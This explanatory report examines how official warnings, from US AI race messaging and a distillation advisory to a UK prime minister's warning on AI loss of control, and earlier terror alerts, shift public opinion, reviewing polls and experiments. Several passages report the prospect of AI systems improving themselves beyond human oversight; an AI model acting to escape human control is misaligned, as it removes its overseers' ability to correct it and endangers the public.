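# How official threat warnings affect public support for AI programmes and AI regulation

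## What official warnings about AI are and how their effects are measured

An official threat warning is a public statement by a government, its agencies or its leaders that a danger exists or is growing. Governments have long issued such warnings about enemy weapons and terrorism, and they now issue them about artificial intelligence (AI). AI warnings are of two kinds. In a warning about a rival, officials say that another country may overtake their own in AI or use AI against it. In a warning about AI's dangers, they say that the technology itself may do serious harm through misuse, accidents or loss of human control.

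Warnings about losing an AI race give a country a reason to hurry, while warnings about the technology itself give it a reason to slow down. The public may not respond that way, and few researchers have tested a real government warning about AI on the people who heard it. Much of the evidence therefore comes from similar cases: American terror alerts, the alarm over Sputnik (the satellite that the Soviet Union launched in 1957) and warnings about China on subjects other than AI. Most of the rest comes from opinion polls and from experiments with short texts that researchers wrote.

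### Warnings about a rival

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens by claiming that the United States is racing other countries for "global dominance" in AI. The White House argues that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. It compares the contest with the space race, which America won. To win this one, the plan proposes removing regulation that slows companies down, building data centres and power supply quickly, and keeping advanced chips away from adversaries.

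The introduction to the White House's Artificial Intelligence Action Plan promises new drugs, new materials and a "golden age", and mentions the danger in only half a sentence, which says that all this is America's "to seize, or to lose". It refers only to "competitors", although later chapters name China. Ford (2025) interpreted the race as one with China in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, a summary for the legal publication Lawfare, and most readers probably did too. The mixture of promise and threat matters for measurement because someone who finishes the introduction wanting more money for AI may be responding to the hope rather than the fear.

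The last pages also contain warnings about AI's dangers. The White House writes that the most powerful systems may soon pose new national security risks in cyberattacks and in the development of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and that AI could give malicious actors new ways to make harmful pathogens. It recommends government testing of frontier models, the most capable at a given time. It would also require every institution with federal research funding to order synthetic genetic material only from suppliers that screen their customers. In one passage it combines the two kinds of warning, writing that because America leads, the risks in American models are probably a preview of what foreign adversaries will soon have. The distinction therefore applies to individual messages, since a single document can contain both kinds. An ordinary reader is more likely to see the warning about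 the AI race, which the government repeats at the top of its web page *AI Action Plan*, than the warning about pathogens on page 23.

Three American security agencies made a narrower accusation in September 2026, about distillation, the practice of training one AI model on the outputs of another. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) from American models since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies called this a threat to American technological leadership, though they acknowledged that distillation is a legitimate research technique. They advised AI companies to watch for suspicious accounts, subtly alter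 the answers that suspected distillers receive, and share intelligence.

Most people outside the industry read headlines about cybersecurity advisories rather than the advisories themselves. Defense One blamed China in its headline, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), but the agencies had accused six companies and thought that Beijing probably knew.

Such a message could either raise or lower a reader's fears. A reader might conclude that China is catching up by unfair means. Or they might conclude that Chinese companies cannot manage without American models, since the agencies described distillation as the core of their strategy and dismissed DeepSeek's publicly quoted training cost of $5.6 million as misleading. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had leaned towards this calmer reading in April. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China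 of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), he argued that the abilities of distilled models might not hold up as American companies get better at detecting distillation.

### Warnings about AI's dangers

On 30 November 2026 the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, gave a warning of the other kind to the Liaison Committee, a House of Commons committee that questions prime ministers. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office's account of his remarks, reports him as saying that AI is advancing towards systems that could build themselves without human control, and that "the world is approaching a dangerous tipping point". He called on nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems. He said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, and that he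 would chair a new Cabinet committee on the subject.

The danger Burnham had in mind is called recursive self-improvement. The AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, explained it the same day in its *Technical primer*. AI companies already use AI to write code and run experiments. Better AI can do more of this research, which in turn produces better AI. Recursive self-improvement is the point at which this loop needs no human. The institute added that nobody knows how far or how fast this will go, and that progress could slow down or speed up.

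Burnham was more guarded before the committee than in the press release. ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), an Associated Press report, reports that the Prime Minister told lawmakers the AI Security Institute believes, though it is not certain, that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them. Burnham also said that AI "could tip" into a technology that creates significant harm. Downing Street published the letter in which the institute had briefed Burnham on the risks (AI Security Institute, 2026). Judging by The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute was blunter about safety methods, saying that present methods have "significant limitations" and that no reliable proof exists that they will work on more powerful systems. The government had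 therefore published versions of its warning at different strengths within one day, so a researcher who wants to test the effect of "the Burnham warning" on the public has to choose which version to use.

ABC News noted that President Trump has made winning the AI race against China a national priority and has dismissed international guardrails. Because Americans and Britons were hearing different messages from their leaders, results from one country may not apply in the other.

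### From the message to what gets built

An official warning affects policy through public opinion only if some people hear it and revise their threat perception, which is how likely and how serious they believe a danger to be. They may then think better of the leader who is handling the danger. A short-lived rise in a leader's approval after a crisis or threat is called a rally effect. They may also favour more public money for military or civilian AI, and accept stricter rules for AI companies or want looser ones. Finally, developers build AI systems that are safer or less safe than they would otherwise have been.

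None of these steps has to follow from the one before. People who already believe a danger is grave cannot become much more convinced of it. Those who do become alarmed may blame the government for letting the danger grow, so that approval falls as alarm rises. Voters can support more spending without being afraid, because they expect it to create jobs. Governments can also increase spending before public opinion changes. By the time Burnham spoke, the Budget had already put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

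The links are especially loose for regulation. In the Action Plan, the White House used the race as an argument against regulating AI companies, but it also asked for other regulations, namely tighter export controls and compulsory screening of orders for genetic material. A voter alarmed about China could consistently support all three policies. Answers to a general question about "AI regulation" will hide these distinctions, so a careful survey has to ask about specific rules. Public support for a rule also does not guarantee safety, since a bill that legislators propose after a warning may never pass, or may pass and work badly.

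### What each kind of study can show

The most direct way to measure a warning's effect is to ask the public the same question before and after it, as researchers have done with American terror alerts. Such polls capture the effect of the whole event, including distorting headlines and opponents' replies, but they also capture the effects of anything else that happened that week. If British support for AI regulation had jumped in early December 2026, for example, polls could not have separated the effect of Burnham's warning from that of a cyberattack. The attack had just forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline, and Burnham said in the same committee session as the warning that AI tools had enabled it.

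It is also hard to find a period before a warning when the public had not already heard similar ones. When the three agencies published their advisory in September 2026, the White House had already made the distillation charge in April, and OpenAI and Anthropic had made it earlier in the year, as Axios reported. Burnham had also spoken about AI risks before. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* records an exchange in parliament that September in which the Prime Minister agreed that AI poses risks to national security. On the same day, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. Because official and unofficial warnings come so close together, if opinion does not change after one of them, that warning may have had no effect, or earlier ones may already have changed opinion.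 Studying many warnings issued on scattered dates would help, because the effects of coinciding events would then tend to cancel out. It would also help to compare people who heard a warning with a similar population that had not.

Survey experiments separate a message's effect from coincidence by giving randomly chosen groups different texts and comparing their answers. Because the groups are random, they differ at the outset only by chance. The treatment effect is the difference in average answers between a group that saw the message and a comparison group. Apart from those chance differences, it measures what the message caused.

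Survey experiments probably overstate the effect of a single warning, because respondents read every line of a text they might otherwise have scrolled past, hear no opposing arguments, and answer questions within minutes. But they also understate the total effect of warnings. The comparison group has been exposed to the real warnings too, so the experiment measures only what one more warning adds.

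Interpreting any such experiment requires knowing what the comparison group read and who the messenger was, meaning the person or body to whom the text attributes the warning. Suppose half the sample reads about China's progress and half about loss of control, and support for faster AI development is ten points higher among the China readers. Either text or both could have caused the gap, and only a third group that read neither can show which. The messenger matters because the same sentences may have different effects when they come from a president, a security agency or a scientist, especially on people who voted for the other party. An experiment with an unattributed paragraph about AI is therefore direct evidence about AI messages but only indirect evidence about official warnings.

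A single poll measures support at one time, without an earlier measurement or a comparison group, but people often read more into it. *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, published by the research institute RAND in October 2025, reports on a survey of 2,000 Americans. Asked to rate from 0 to 10 how important it is that the United States lead the world in AI, 37 percent answered 10 and 72 percent answered 6 or more. Concern about China becoming the leader was about as high, with 38 percent answering 10 and 72 percent answering 6 or more. RAND presented the figures as a sign that the public shared the Action Plan's outlook.

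The White House plan cannot have persuaded anyone in RAND's sample, because RAND ran its survey in the spring and the White House published the plan in July. Earlier official messages may still have influenced respondents. Trump had signed an order on American leadership in AI in January, and Vice President Vance had argued in Paris in February that restricting AI would paralyse a highly promising technology. But the chatbot of the Chinese company DeepSeek had also reached the top of the Apple and Google app stores in January, and a single survey cannot separate the effect of official messages from the effect of that event.

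RAND also compared respondents with one another. Those more familiar with AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about Chinese leadership, and RAND inferred that the worry comes from attitudes to China in general rather than from fears about AI. The inference is reasonable, but it rests on a correlation. RAND controlled for sex, education and age, and people who know AI well differ from others in more ways than these. Respondents could also answer 10 without having to give anything up. The same public can respond quite differently when forced to choose between two policies, such as safety rules or speed. The DeepSeek downloads suggest that people do not always act on such ratings, although those who worried and those who downloaded it may have been different people.

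### Levels, changes and the size of the sample

The level of public support is separate from a warning's effect on it. If 72 percent of people who read a warning want their country to lead in AI, and so do 72 percent of those who read nothing, support is high but the treatment effect is zero. A warning can also have a large effect without producing majority support, as when it raises support for a measure from 20 to 30 percent.

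A level is easy to estimate. With 2,000 respondents, a simple random sample gives a margin of error of about 2 points either way. A difference between two groups is much harder, because chance disturbs both of them. Take an experiment with 500 people in each group and support near 50 percent. The standard error of the difference, roughly the size of gap that luck alone tends to produce, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 500 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 500) = √0.001 ≈ 0.032,

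or 3.2 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95 percent margin, about 6 points. Even if the message did nothing whatever, 19 out of 20 such experiments would show a gap of anywhere up to 6 points in one direction or the other.

Suppose the warning raises support by 3 points, which could decide a close vote. Even if an experiment estimated that effect exactly, its margin of error of 6 points would leave a range from a fall of 3 points to a rise of 9, so the researchers would report no significant effect. Only about one such experiment in six would detect the change.

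| People in each group | 95% margin on the difference | Chance of detecting a true 3-point effect |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 8.8 points | 10% |
| 500 | 6.2 points | 16% |
| 1,000 | 4.4 points | 27% |
| 2,000 | 3.1 points | 47% |
| 4,400 | 2.1 points | 80% |

The same arithmetic applies to two polls taken before and after a warning, and weighting a sample to resemble the population usually widens the margins of error. A small study can therefore find "no significant effect" even when a warning changed opinion. Small studies that do find a significant effect can exaggerate it. With 500 people per group, only a gap of more than 6 points counts as significant, so every experiment that correctly detects the 3-point rise reports it as more than twice its true size.

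Comparisons between parties need even larger samples. If each group of 500 contains 250 supporters of each party, the margin of error is about 9 points for the effect within one party and about 12 points for the difference between the two parties' effects. A survey of 1,000 people that finds similar reactions among Republicans and Democrats therefore rules out only a very large gap between them.

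## Do government warnings raise support for leaders?

The idea that danger helps leaders owes much to the political scientist John Mueller, who studied American poll ratings in *Presidential Popularity from Truman to Johnson* (1970). Mueller argued that certain international events produce a rally effect because the country unites behind its leader. Such an event had to involve the United States and the president directly and be specific, dramatic and sharply focused. He left out gradual developments, however important, because he expected their effect on opinion to be too diffuse.

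The evidence that government warnings raise support for leaders is much more mixed than the evidence that attacks do. The standard example of an attack raising support is 11 September 2001 (9/11). Approval of President George W. Bush was 51 percent on 10 September and 86 percent five days later. *The Threat of Terrorism and Support for the 2008 Presidential Candidates* (Willer and Adams, 2008) reports that this was the largest change between consecutive approval polls that Gallup had recorded. But an attack that kills thousands of people is a far stronger stimulus than an official's statement that one may come.

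Researchers disagree about why rallies happen. Social identity theorists argue that people who feel threatened by outsiders become more loyal to their own group and to the leader who symbolises it. If so, even a struggling president should gain support, as Jimmy Carter did after Iranians attacked the American embassy in Tehran in 1979. Richard Brody, in *Assessing the President* (1991), put more weight on opposition politicians, who tend to hold back criticism early in a crisis, so people who follow the news hear little against the president. Psychologists have looked to emotion instead, and disagree about whether rallies happen because frightened people want a protector or because angry people want someone who will hit back.

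Whether a warning should raise support depends on which account is right. If group loyalty drives the rally, a terror alert should help the president because it points to a foreign enemy. On Brody's account, it may do nothing, because it gives the opposition little reason to hold back criticism, especially in an election year.

### Terror alerts and Bush's approval

In 2004, Robb Willer, then a doctoral student in sociology at Cornell University, tested whether terrorism warnings raised President Bush's approval. He compared 131 Gallup polls with the 26 occasions between February 2001 and May 2004 when a federal agency reported an increased threat of terrorism, according to an Associated Press report in The New York Sun's *Election Desk*. He took the warnings from the Washington Post, according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *Grad Finds Correlation Between Warnings, Approval*, and included more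 than changes in the government's colour-coded alert level. Bush's approval rose by an average of 2.75 percentage points in the week after a warning.

A simple average could mislead, because warnings often came at eventful times. A blog, The Raw Prawn (2004), listed the variables with which Willer dealt with this. His full model had roughly this form:

approval now = a + b₁ to b₄ × (approval in each of the last four polls) + c₁ × (warnings in the past week) + c₂ × (warnings one to two weeks ago) + c₃ × (warnings two to three weeks ago) + major events

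The analysis includes earlier polls because approval changes slowly, so last week's rating is the best guess for this week's. It also includes major events, namely 9/11, the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, the capture of Saddam Hussein and the release of the Abu Ghraib prison photographs. If it left them out, it would attribute the effect of Saddam's capture on approval to a warning issued that week.

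Of the three warning terms, only c₁ differed clearly from zero, with a result that chance alone would produce less than one time in a hundred. Warnings more than a week old had no significant effect of their own. The rise in approval may still last longer than a week, because last week's approval helps to predict this week's, so part of any rise carries over through b₁ even if c₂ and c₃ are zero. Willer called his analysis of duration inconclusive.

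Willer also reported that warnings raised approval of Bush's handling of the economy, which has nothing to do with terrorism. He called this a halo effect, in which people who admire someone in one respect come to admire them in others. Bush's rating on the economy had risen from 54 percent in July 2001 to 72 percent that October, after the attacks. The evidence that warnings alone had the same effect is weak. The result was significant only at the 10 percent level, and as The Raw Prawn pointed out, the model included no unemployment or growth figures.

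Even the main effect, a rise of 2.75 points, is small. A historian told the Associated Press it was "barely noteworthy". The rise is within the margin of error when comparing two ordinary polls, so nobody could have been sure of it after any single warning.

Nacos, Bloch-Elkon and Shapiro (2007), in *Post-9/11 Terrorism Threats, News Coverage, and Public Perceptions in the United States*, reported a much stronger link. They compared the number of statements officials made about the terrorist threat each month from October 2001 to December 2004 with Bush's monthly approval ratings. The correlation was 0.68, and each additional statement in a month was associated with an overall approval rating almost 4 points higher. The figure for approval of Bush's handling of terrorism was similar.

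Effects as large as 4 points per statement are hard to believe. By their count, officials made no such statements in January 2003 and five in February. Bush's rating on terrorism should therefore have risen by 20 points, but it rose by 3, from 71 to 74 percent. Most of the correlation more likely arose because both series were falling, which would make them correlate even if neither affected the other. Officials gave fewer warnings as time passed after 9/11, and Bush's approval fell from its unusually high peak over the same years.

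Nacos and colleagues are more persuasive on how warnings reached the public. When the government raised a national or local alert, the evening news on ABC, CBS and NBC led with it every time, and coverage of raised national alerts averaged 5 minutes and 20 seconds. Lowered national alerts got about a minute and a half, if the networks mentioned them at all, and reports of lowered alerts led the programme only 13 percent of the time. If the warnings failed to raise support for Bush, it was not for lack of news coverage.

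Davis and Silver (2004) made a cleaner comparison in *The Threat of Terrorism, Presidential Approval, and the 2004 Election*. They used Michigan State University surveys that happened to be under way during six major warnings between February 2002 and May 2004, and compared people who answered on or before the day of a warning with people who answered in the six days after it. The warnings did not determine who picked up the phone on which day, so the two groups should have been alike in other respects.

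Concern about another attack rose after five of the six warnings. Excluding the alert that coincided with the Iraq war, the share of people who were very or somewhat concerned rose by 5 points on average and was back to its earlier level a week later. Bush's approval rose only after the alert of 17 March 2003, the day he gave Saddam Hussein 48 hours to leave Iraq. It rose sharply and stayed high for weeks, but by then the United States had invaded. Davis and Silver concluded that presidents benefit from acting decisively, but not from vague events that only make people anxious.

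### Why the studies disagree

Willer's study covered almost the same period of Bush's presidency as Davis and Silver's, so changes in the times or in his popularity cannot explain why Willer found a rise in support and Davis and Silver did not. The studies counted different warnings, and many of Willer's 26 never became national alerts. But it would be odd if minor warnings raised support for Bush and major ones did not.

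The studies may disagree less than they appear to, because Davis and Silver had few interviews to work with. A typical Michigan survey reached about 1,000 people over four to six weeks, or some 140 to 210 in any six-day window. Pooling five such surveys gives perhaps 700 to 1,100 people interviewed just after a warning. Even with twice as many in the comparison group, the margin of error on the change in approval would be around 4 points. A sample this size could detect a 5-point rise in concern but could not rule out Willer's 2.75-point rise in approval.

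Willer's method had the opposite weakness, a risk of finding an effect that was not there. Mabel Berezin, a sociologist at Cornell, said at the time that it would be interesting to see whether leaders raise the alert when they need more approval. Whitaker later examined the two and a half years after 9/11 in a doctoral dissertation, *Terrorism warnings as strategic appeals* (2012), and found that warnings did tend to come when approval was lower. This does not prove that officials timed them for political gain, although Whitaker thought that strategy played a part. Whatever the reason, the timing could bias Willer's estimate, because an unusually low rating tends to recover anyway and a warning issued during the dip will seem to have helped. Willer's controls for earlier polls should have removed most of this bias, though perhaps not all.

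Whitaker also found that press coverage of the administration tended to become more favourable after each alert. This is roughly what Brody's account requires, since the public can follow a change of tone only if it appears in the news.

Research on actual attacks also suggests that the size of the effect depends on the method. Godefroidt, in *How Terrorism Does (and Does Not) Affect Citizens' Political Attitudes*, combined about 325 studies with more than 400,000 respondents and found a statistically significant but small rally effect. Effects were larger in studies of Islamist violence, in studies from the United States or Israel, and in cross-sectional studies, which compare different people at one time. Willer's study was not cross-sectional, but it concerned Islamist terrorism in the United States, a setting in which researchers tend to find larger effects. Political scientists who compared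 answers from before and after jihadist attacks, much as Davis and Silver did with alerts, reported their result in The Loop's *Terrorist attacks rarely increase trust in political leaders*. If real attacks often fail to raise trust in leaders, a large and dependable effect from warnings would be surprising.

The leader's popularity may matter more over longer periods. Davis and Silver found that in late 2001, 93 percent of Americans who were very concerned about another attack approved of Bush, compared with 76 percent of those who were not at all concerned. In Michigan in the spring of 2004, the pattern was reversed, and 29 percent of the very concerned approved of him, compared with 59 percent of the unconcerned. Worry may have turned people against Bush, or people who had already turned against him may have stopped trusting him to keep them safe. Either way, people alarmed by a warning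 in 2004 were increasingly likely to blame the president for the danger.

By 2008 Willer no longer found that warnings raised support for leaders. He and Nick Adams showed a randomly chosen half of 1,282 Americans a news article in which Bush administration officials warned of a possible attack on the scale of 9/11. Those who read it gave homeland security a higher priority, but their approval of Bush was practically the same as in the comparison group, at 2.69 against 2.73 on a six-point scale. Support for John McCain, the Republican candidate to succeed Bush, was 31 percent among those who read the warning and 34 percent among those who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among self-described moderates, however, McCain's support was 17 percent with the warning and 28 percent without it, a statistically significant difference.

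To reconcile these findings, Willer and Adams proposed that a threat makes people think about the leader's foreign policy, which helps leaders whose policy is popular and hurts those whose policy is not. This fits Bush's decline and the Spanish election of 2004, when Spain voted out a conservative government that had supported the Iraq war. The election took place days after the Madrid train bombings.

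Their own experiment is weaker evidence for the rule than it may seem. They examined moderates after finding no effect overall. If McCain lost 11 points among moderates, who made up 40 percent of the sample, and 3 points in total, he must have gained about 2 points among everyone else. The rule does not predict that gain, which may be noise. Bush should have lost the most support under the rule, since the unpopular policies were his. The researchers suggest that his approval could hardly go lower, but it averaged 2.7 on a scale that starts at 1, so it had some room to fall.

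A warning can also change what people think of a leader without changing whether they approve of the job the leader is doing. Vanderbilt University's *Terrorist warnings affect political attitudes, says Vanderbilt researcher* (2009) describes experiments by the political scientists Merolla and Zechmeister. Participants who had read about terrorist threats were more inclined to see Republican incumbents than their Democratic challengers as strong leaders. They also blamed Bush less for failures such as the faulty intelligence on Iraq.

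A terror warning alone probably raised Bush's approval by 0 to 3 points while he was popular, and probably no longer helped him by 2008. The large increases in his approval followed an attack and the start of a war.

### Anger and anxiety

One reason for such small averages may be that warnings provoke opposing reactions. Huddy, Feldman and colleagues (2005) interviewed 1,549 American adults between October 2001 and March 2002 for *Threat, Anxiety, and Support of Antiterrorism Policies*. They distinguished believing that another attack was a serious danger from feeling anxious about it. The two were correlated at 0.57, but many people held the belief without feeling very anxious. About 86 percent were very or somewhat concerned about another attack, while fewer than a third had felt scared or frightened at least sometimes.

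People who perceived a greater threat were more likely to approve of Bush, and people who felt more anxious were less likely to. In the survey as a whole 90 percent approved, which left little room for differences, so the gaps were widest among people who would normally have opposed a Republican president. The researchers' estimates hold the respondent's other characteristics constant:

| Respondent | Approval of Bush, high instead of low perceived threat | Approval of Bush, high instead of low anxiety |
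|---|---|---|
| White male independent | +10 points | −8 points |
| White male strong Democrat | +19 points | −14 points |
| Black male strong Democrat | +30 points | −22 points |

Huddy and colleagues explain the difference by arguing that people who see a threat want their government to strike at the enemy, while anxious people want to avoid further risk, and Bush was waging a war that might provoke more attacks. Support for military action followed the same pattern.

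The interviewers asked how people felt when they thought about the attacks "and the U.S. response", so someone who disliked Bush's response might have reported feeling worried for that reason. The researchers asked many of the same people again in October 2002, this time only about terrorists. People who had been anxious before tended to be anxious still, and anxious people were more opposed to war with Iraq. The wording is therefore less likely to explain the whole result, although this evidence concerns the war and not Bush's approval. Davis and Silver later found worried people turning against Bush, so the benefit he got from perceived threat probably depended on the trust people had in him just after 9/11.

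If anxiety lowers approval, something else must produce the rally. Earlier theories held that anxious people turn to a leader for security, but Lambert and colleagues argue in *Threat, Politics, and Attitudes* that people rally because they are angry at whoever attacked them. This fits both the surge in support after 9/11 and the lack of one after most alerts, since an alert warns of an attack that may happen, and there is not yet an attacker to be angry at.

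In January 2016, Bradshaw and Kenski gave 499 Americans news articles that made the armed group Islamic State look either more or less dangerous to the United States (*Social Identity and Group Emotion*, 2019). The more threatening articles made people angrier and more fearful when they thought of themselves as Americans, but had no significant effect on how they felt as individuals. Angrier participants were more supportive of airstrikes and of sending troops, while fear made no significant difference to support for either.

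The researchers also reported that anger linked the threatening articles to presidential approval, as they had predicted. But they coded approval of Barack Obama as 0 and disapproval as 1, so a positive link with anger means that angrier people were more likely to disapprove. Republicans and conservatives also scored higher on this measure, which makes sense only if higher scores mean disapproval of a Democratic president. Anger at an enemy can evidently accompany, or turn into, anger at a leader who seems not to be dealing with that enemy. The experiment cannot show which happened, because the researchers randomly assigned the articles but not the anger, and Obama's opponents may simply have been angrier to begin with. Whitaker, who also measured fear and anger after showing people news about terrorism, found that neither was related to presidential approval.

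### Would a warning about AI produce a rally?

None of these researchers measured a leader's approval after a warning about AI, so their findings are only indirect evidence on this question. Most of the conditions that favoured a rally after 9/11 are missing in the case of AI.

The threat from AI develops slowly. When Andy Burnham told MPs in November 2026 that the world was approaching a tipping point, he was describing a process with no date, the kind of development that Mueller left out of his study. Terror alerts warned of attacks that might come within days and led the evening news, but they raised concern for less than a week.

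AI warnings also give people less reason to be angry at an outsider. Some do identify a foreign rival, as when American agencies accused Chinese companies of copying American models. But that accusation concerns a commercial wrong with no visible victims, which seems unlikely to anger the public as a violent attack would. Warnings about the dangers of AI itself may identify no enemy. The companies building AI are often domestic, and people who blame them may also blame the government for failing to restrain them.

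Such a warning may even provoke fear, which helps leaders less than anger does. Bradshaw and Kenski draw on a theory that people become angry at a threat when they feel certain and in control, and afraid when they feel neither. An official who says that humans may lose control of AI, and that nobody knows how soon, describes almost exactly the conditions for fear. If the pattern Huddy and colleagues found also holds for AI, a leader would do better to convince people that the danger is real without making them anxious, which is difficult in one speech.

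Two other conditions depend more on the leader. The first is dramatic action. Bush's approval rose with the ultimatum and the invasion, and a Cabinet committee and a proposed international compact are much milder steps. Second, if Willer and Adams are right that a threat draws attention to the leader's policy on AI, that policy would have to be reasonably popular. A president who warns that China is catching up invites the question of why it was able to, and one who has rejected limits on AI may lose support when his own agencies describe its dangers. If the opposition loudly makes these criticisms, Brody's condition fails too. A deadly attack in which a foreign government used AI would be much closer to the events Mueller had in mind, but any rally would then follow the attack, not the warning.

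Pollsters could test some of this cheaply with any British survey that was already under way on 30 November 2026, by comparing people interviewed before and after Burnham spoke. Davis and Silver used the same method. But only a very large survey could detect a rise as small as the one Willer found, and that week's cyberattack would still make the result harder to interpret.

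## How warnings about China change policy views and party divisions

A warning can change what people want the government to do without changing their approval of its leader. Willer and Adams found in 2008 that readers of a terrorism warning gave homeland security a higher priority but thought no better of Bush. For AI, the closest cases are warnings about China, which political scientists have tested on several large samples. These studies are about China in general and are only indirect evidence about AI, except for the arms-race experiment in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, which fits better under military AI. Pollsters have asked directly about China's progress in AI but have not tested the effect of a warning.

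### What Americans already believe

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* reports on a survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026. In the survey, 36 percent said China was more advanced in developing AI, 12 percent said the United States was, 18 percent said the two were about equal, and 33 percent were not sure. Forty-three percent said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in AI, 34 percent said it was somewhat important, and 22 percent said it was not too or not at all important.

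Officials usually warn that China may overtake America. People who think China is already ahead have little to learn from this, and some may find it reassuring because it implies that America still leads. The third of Americans who are unsure which country is ahead have more to learn from the warning.

In RAND's survey, 38 percent of respondents also gave the highest possible score for concern about Chinese leadership in AI. A warning might worry them further, but their scores could not rise, which researchers call a ceiling effect. If the warning raised everyone else's score by half a point, the average would rise by only about 0.3.

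RAND inferred that this concern comes from attitudes to China in general. If so, a warning about Chinese AI should have much the same effect as other warnings about China, which is the best reason to use the experiments below as a guide.

Democrats and Republicans start from different beliefs. In Pew's survey, which counts independents who lean towards a party with that party, 43 percent of Democrats and 30 percent of Republicans thought China was ahead in AI. Yet only 34 percent of Democrats considered American leadership extremely or very important, compared with 54 percent of Republicans. More news of Chinese progress may not change the views of the many Democrats who already believe that China is strong in AI and are not very concerned about it.

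### The same warning from experts and from Trump

American commentators have often hoped that a rising China would unite the country, as the Soviet Union supposedly did during the Cold War. The political scientist Rachel Myrick tested this idea in a study published in 2021. She measured whether the parties moved closer in their views of the enemy and of what to do about it, and whether their supporters disliked each other less, which political scientists call a fall in affective polarisation.

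Past crises give little support to the idea that foreign threats unite the parties. Myrick trained software to predict politicians' parties from what they said in Congress about hostile countries between 1873 and 2017. If crises had united the parties, the software should have made more mistakes during them, but any such effect was small, inconsistent and mostly limited to crises before 1940. In 1,457 Gallup surveys from 1953 to 2012, the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' approval of the president did narrow during crises, but about half of that narrowing had disappeared by the next survey, usually a week or two later.

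Myrick then ran a survey experiment on 2,500 American adults in June 2019. A fifth read nothing, and the rest read a short summary of a real report that American intelligence agencies present to Congress each year. The summary put the risk of conflict with China higher than at any time since the end of the Cold War, and it listed China's military expansion, its spying and its ability to disrupt power grids with cyberattacks. Half of these readers saw the warning attributed to "nonpartisan experts", along with the report's cover, and the other half saw it attributed to the Trump administration, along with a picture of Trump.

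All participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that China was a threat to the United States. In *Do External Threats Increase Bipartisanship in the United States?*, Yeung and Xu report that among those who had read nothing, Republicans averaged 4.7 and Democrats 4.2. This gap of 0.5 points was about a third as large among people who read the experts' version and about twice as large, roughly a full point, among those who read the Trump version. Yeung and Xu later repeated the experiment.

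The Trump version of the warning alarmed Republicans more than the experts' version did, while Democrats reacted about equally to both. Trump's name therefore divided the parties by increasing Republicans' alarm, without making Democrats less worried about China.

Reading the warning also made people more willing to accept the use of military force against China. The experts' version did not narrow the gap between the parties on this question, but the version with Trump's name widened it by about nine percentage points, roughly doubling it. This result is less certain than the one on threat perception. With about 1,000 people reading each version, half from each party, the margin of error on a change in the gap is at least 8 points.

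Neither version did much to reduce hostility between the parties. Participants rated Democrats and Republicans on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100, and the gap between their ratings of their own party and the other party shrank by only 1 to 3 points, which could easily be due to chance. Some participants had also read that a coming "ideological battle" with China would threaten democracy and human rights, and they were no friendlier to the other party.

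Myrick's experiment used only one politician, Trump, so it cannot distinguish the effect of his warnings in particular from the effect of warnings by any president of the other party. The picture may also have mattered, since readers might overlook the words "Trump administration" more easily than Trump's face.

### Testing Biden, Trump and experts in 2023

In September 2023, Eddy Yeung and Weifang Xu randomly assigned Americans to read nothing or to read a warning from the Biden administration, the Trump administration or nonpartisan experts. They analysed the 3,334 participants who sided with one of the two parties, and published the study in 2025. They again drew the warning from real intelligence reports, using only points that both administrations had made. The warning described China as building a world-class military, stealing information, threatening America's technological competitiveness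 and subsidising its own companies.

Readers had to stay on the page for at least 20 seconds and then write a few sentences about it. Afterwards they rated their support for four policies on a five-point scale: higher military spending, limits on scientific exchange with China, less trade with China even at a cost to consumers, and financial support for American companies in strategic industries. Calculated from Yeung and Xu's estimates, which adjust for participants' other characteristics, the warnings raised support by this many points:

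| Policy | Republicans: Biden | Republicans: Trump | Republicans: experts | Democrats: Biden | Democrats: Trump | Democrats: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military spending | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Limits on scientific exchange | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Less trade | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| Support for industry | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
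| Average | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.26 |

All 24 estimates are positive, although several are too small to tell apart from zero. A rise of 0.2 is modest, equivalent to one person in five moving up one step, for example from "neither support nor oppose" to "somewhat support".

Support rose in both parties, and the gap between them hardly changed. Among people who read no warning, Republicans were 0.4 to 0.5 points more supportive than Democrats of every policy except help for industry, on which the parties agreed. Yeung and Xu compared the parties' reactions for each of the 12 combinations of messenger and policy, and found only one statistically significant difference. In that case, Biden's warning raised support for limits on scientific exchange by 0.24 points more among Democrats than among Republicans, which narrowed the gap.

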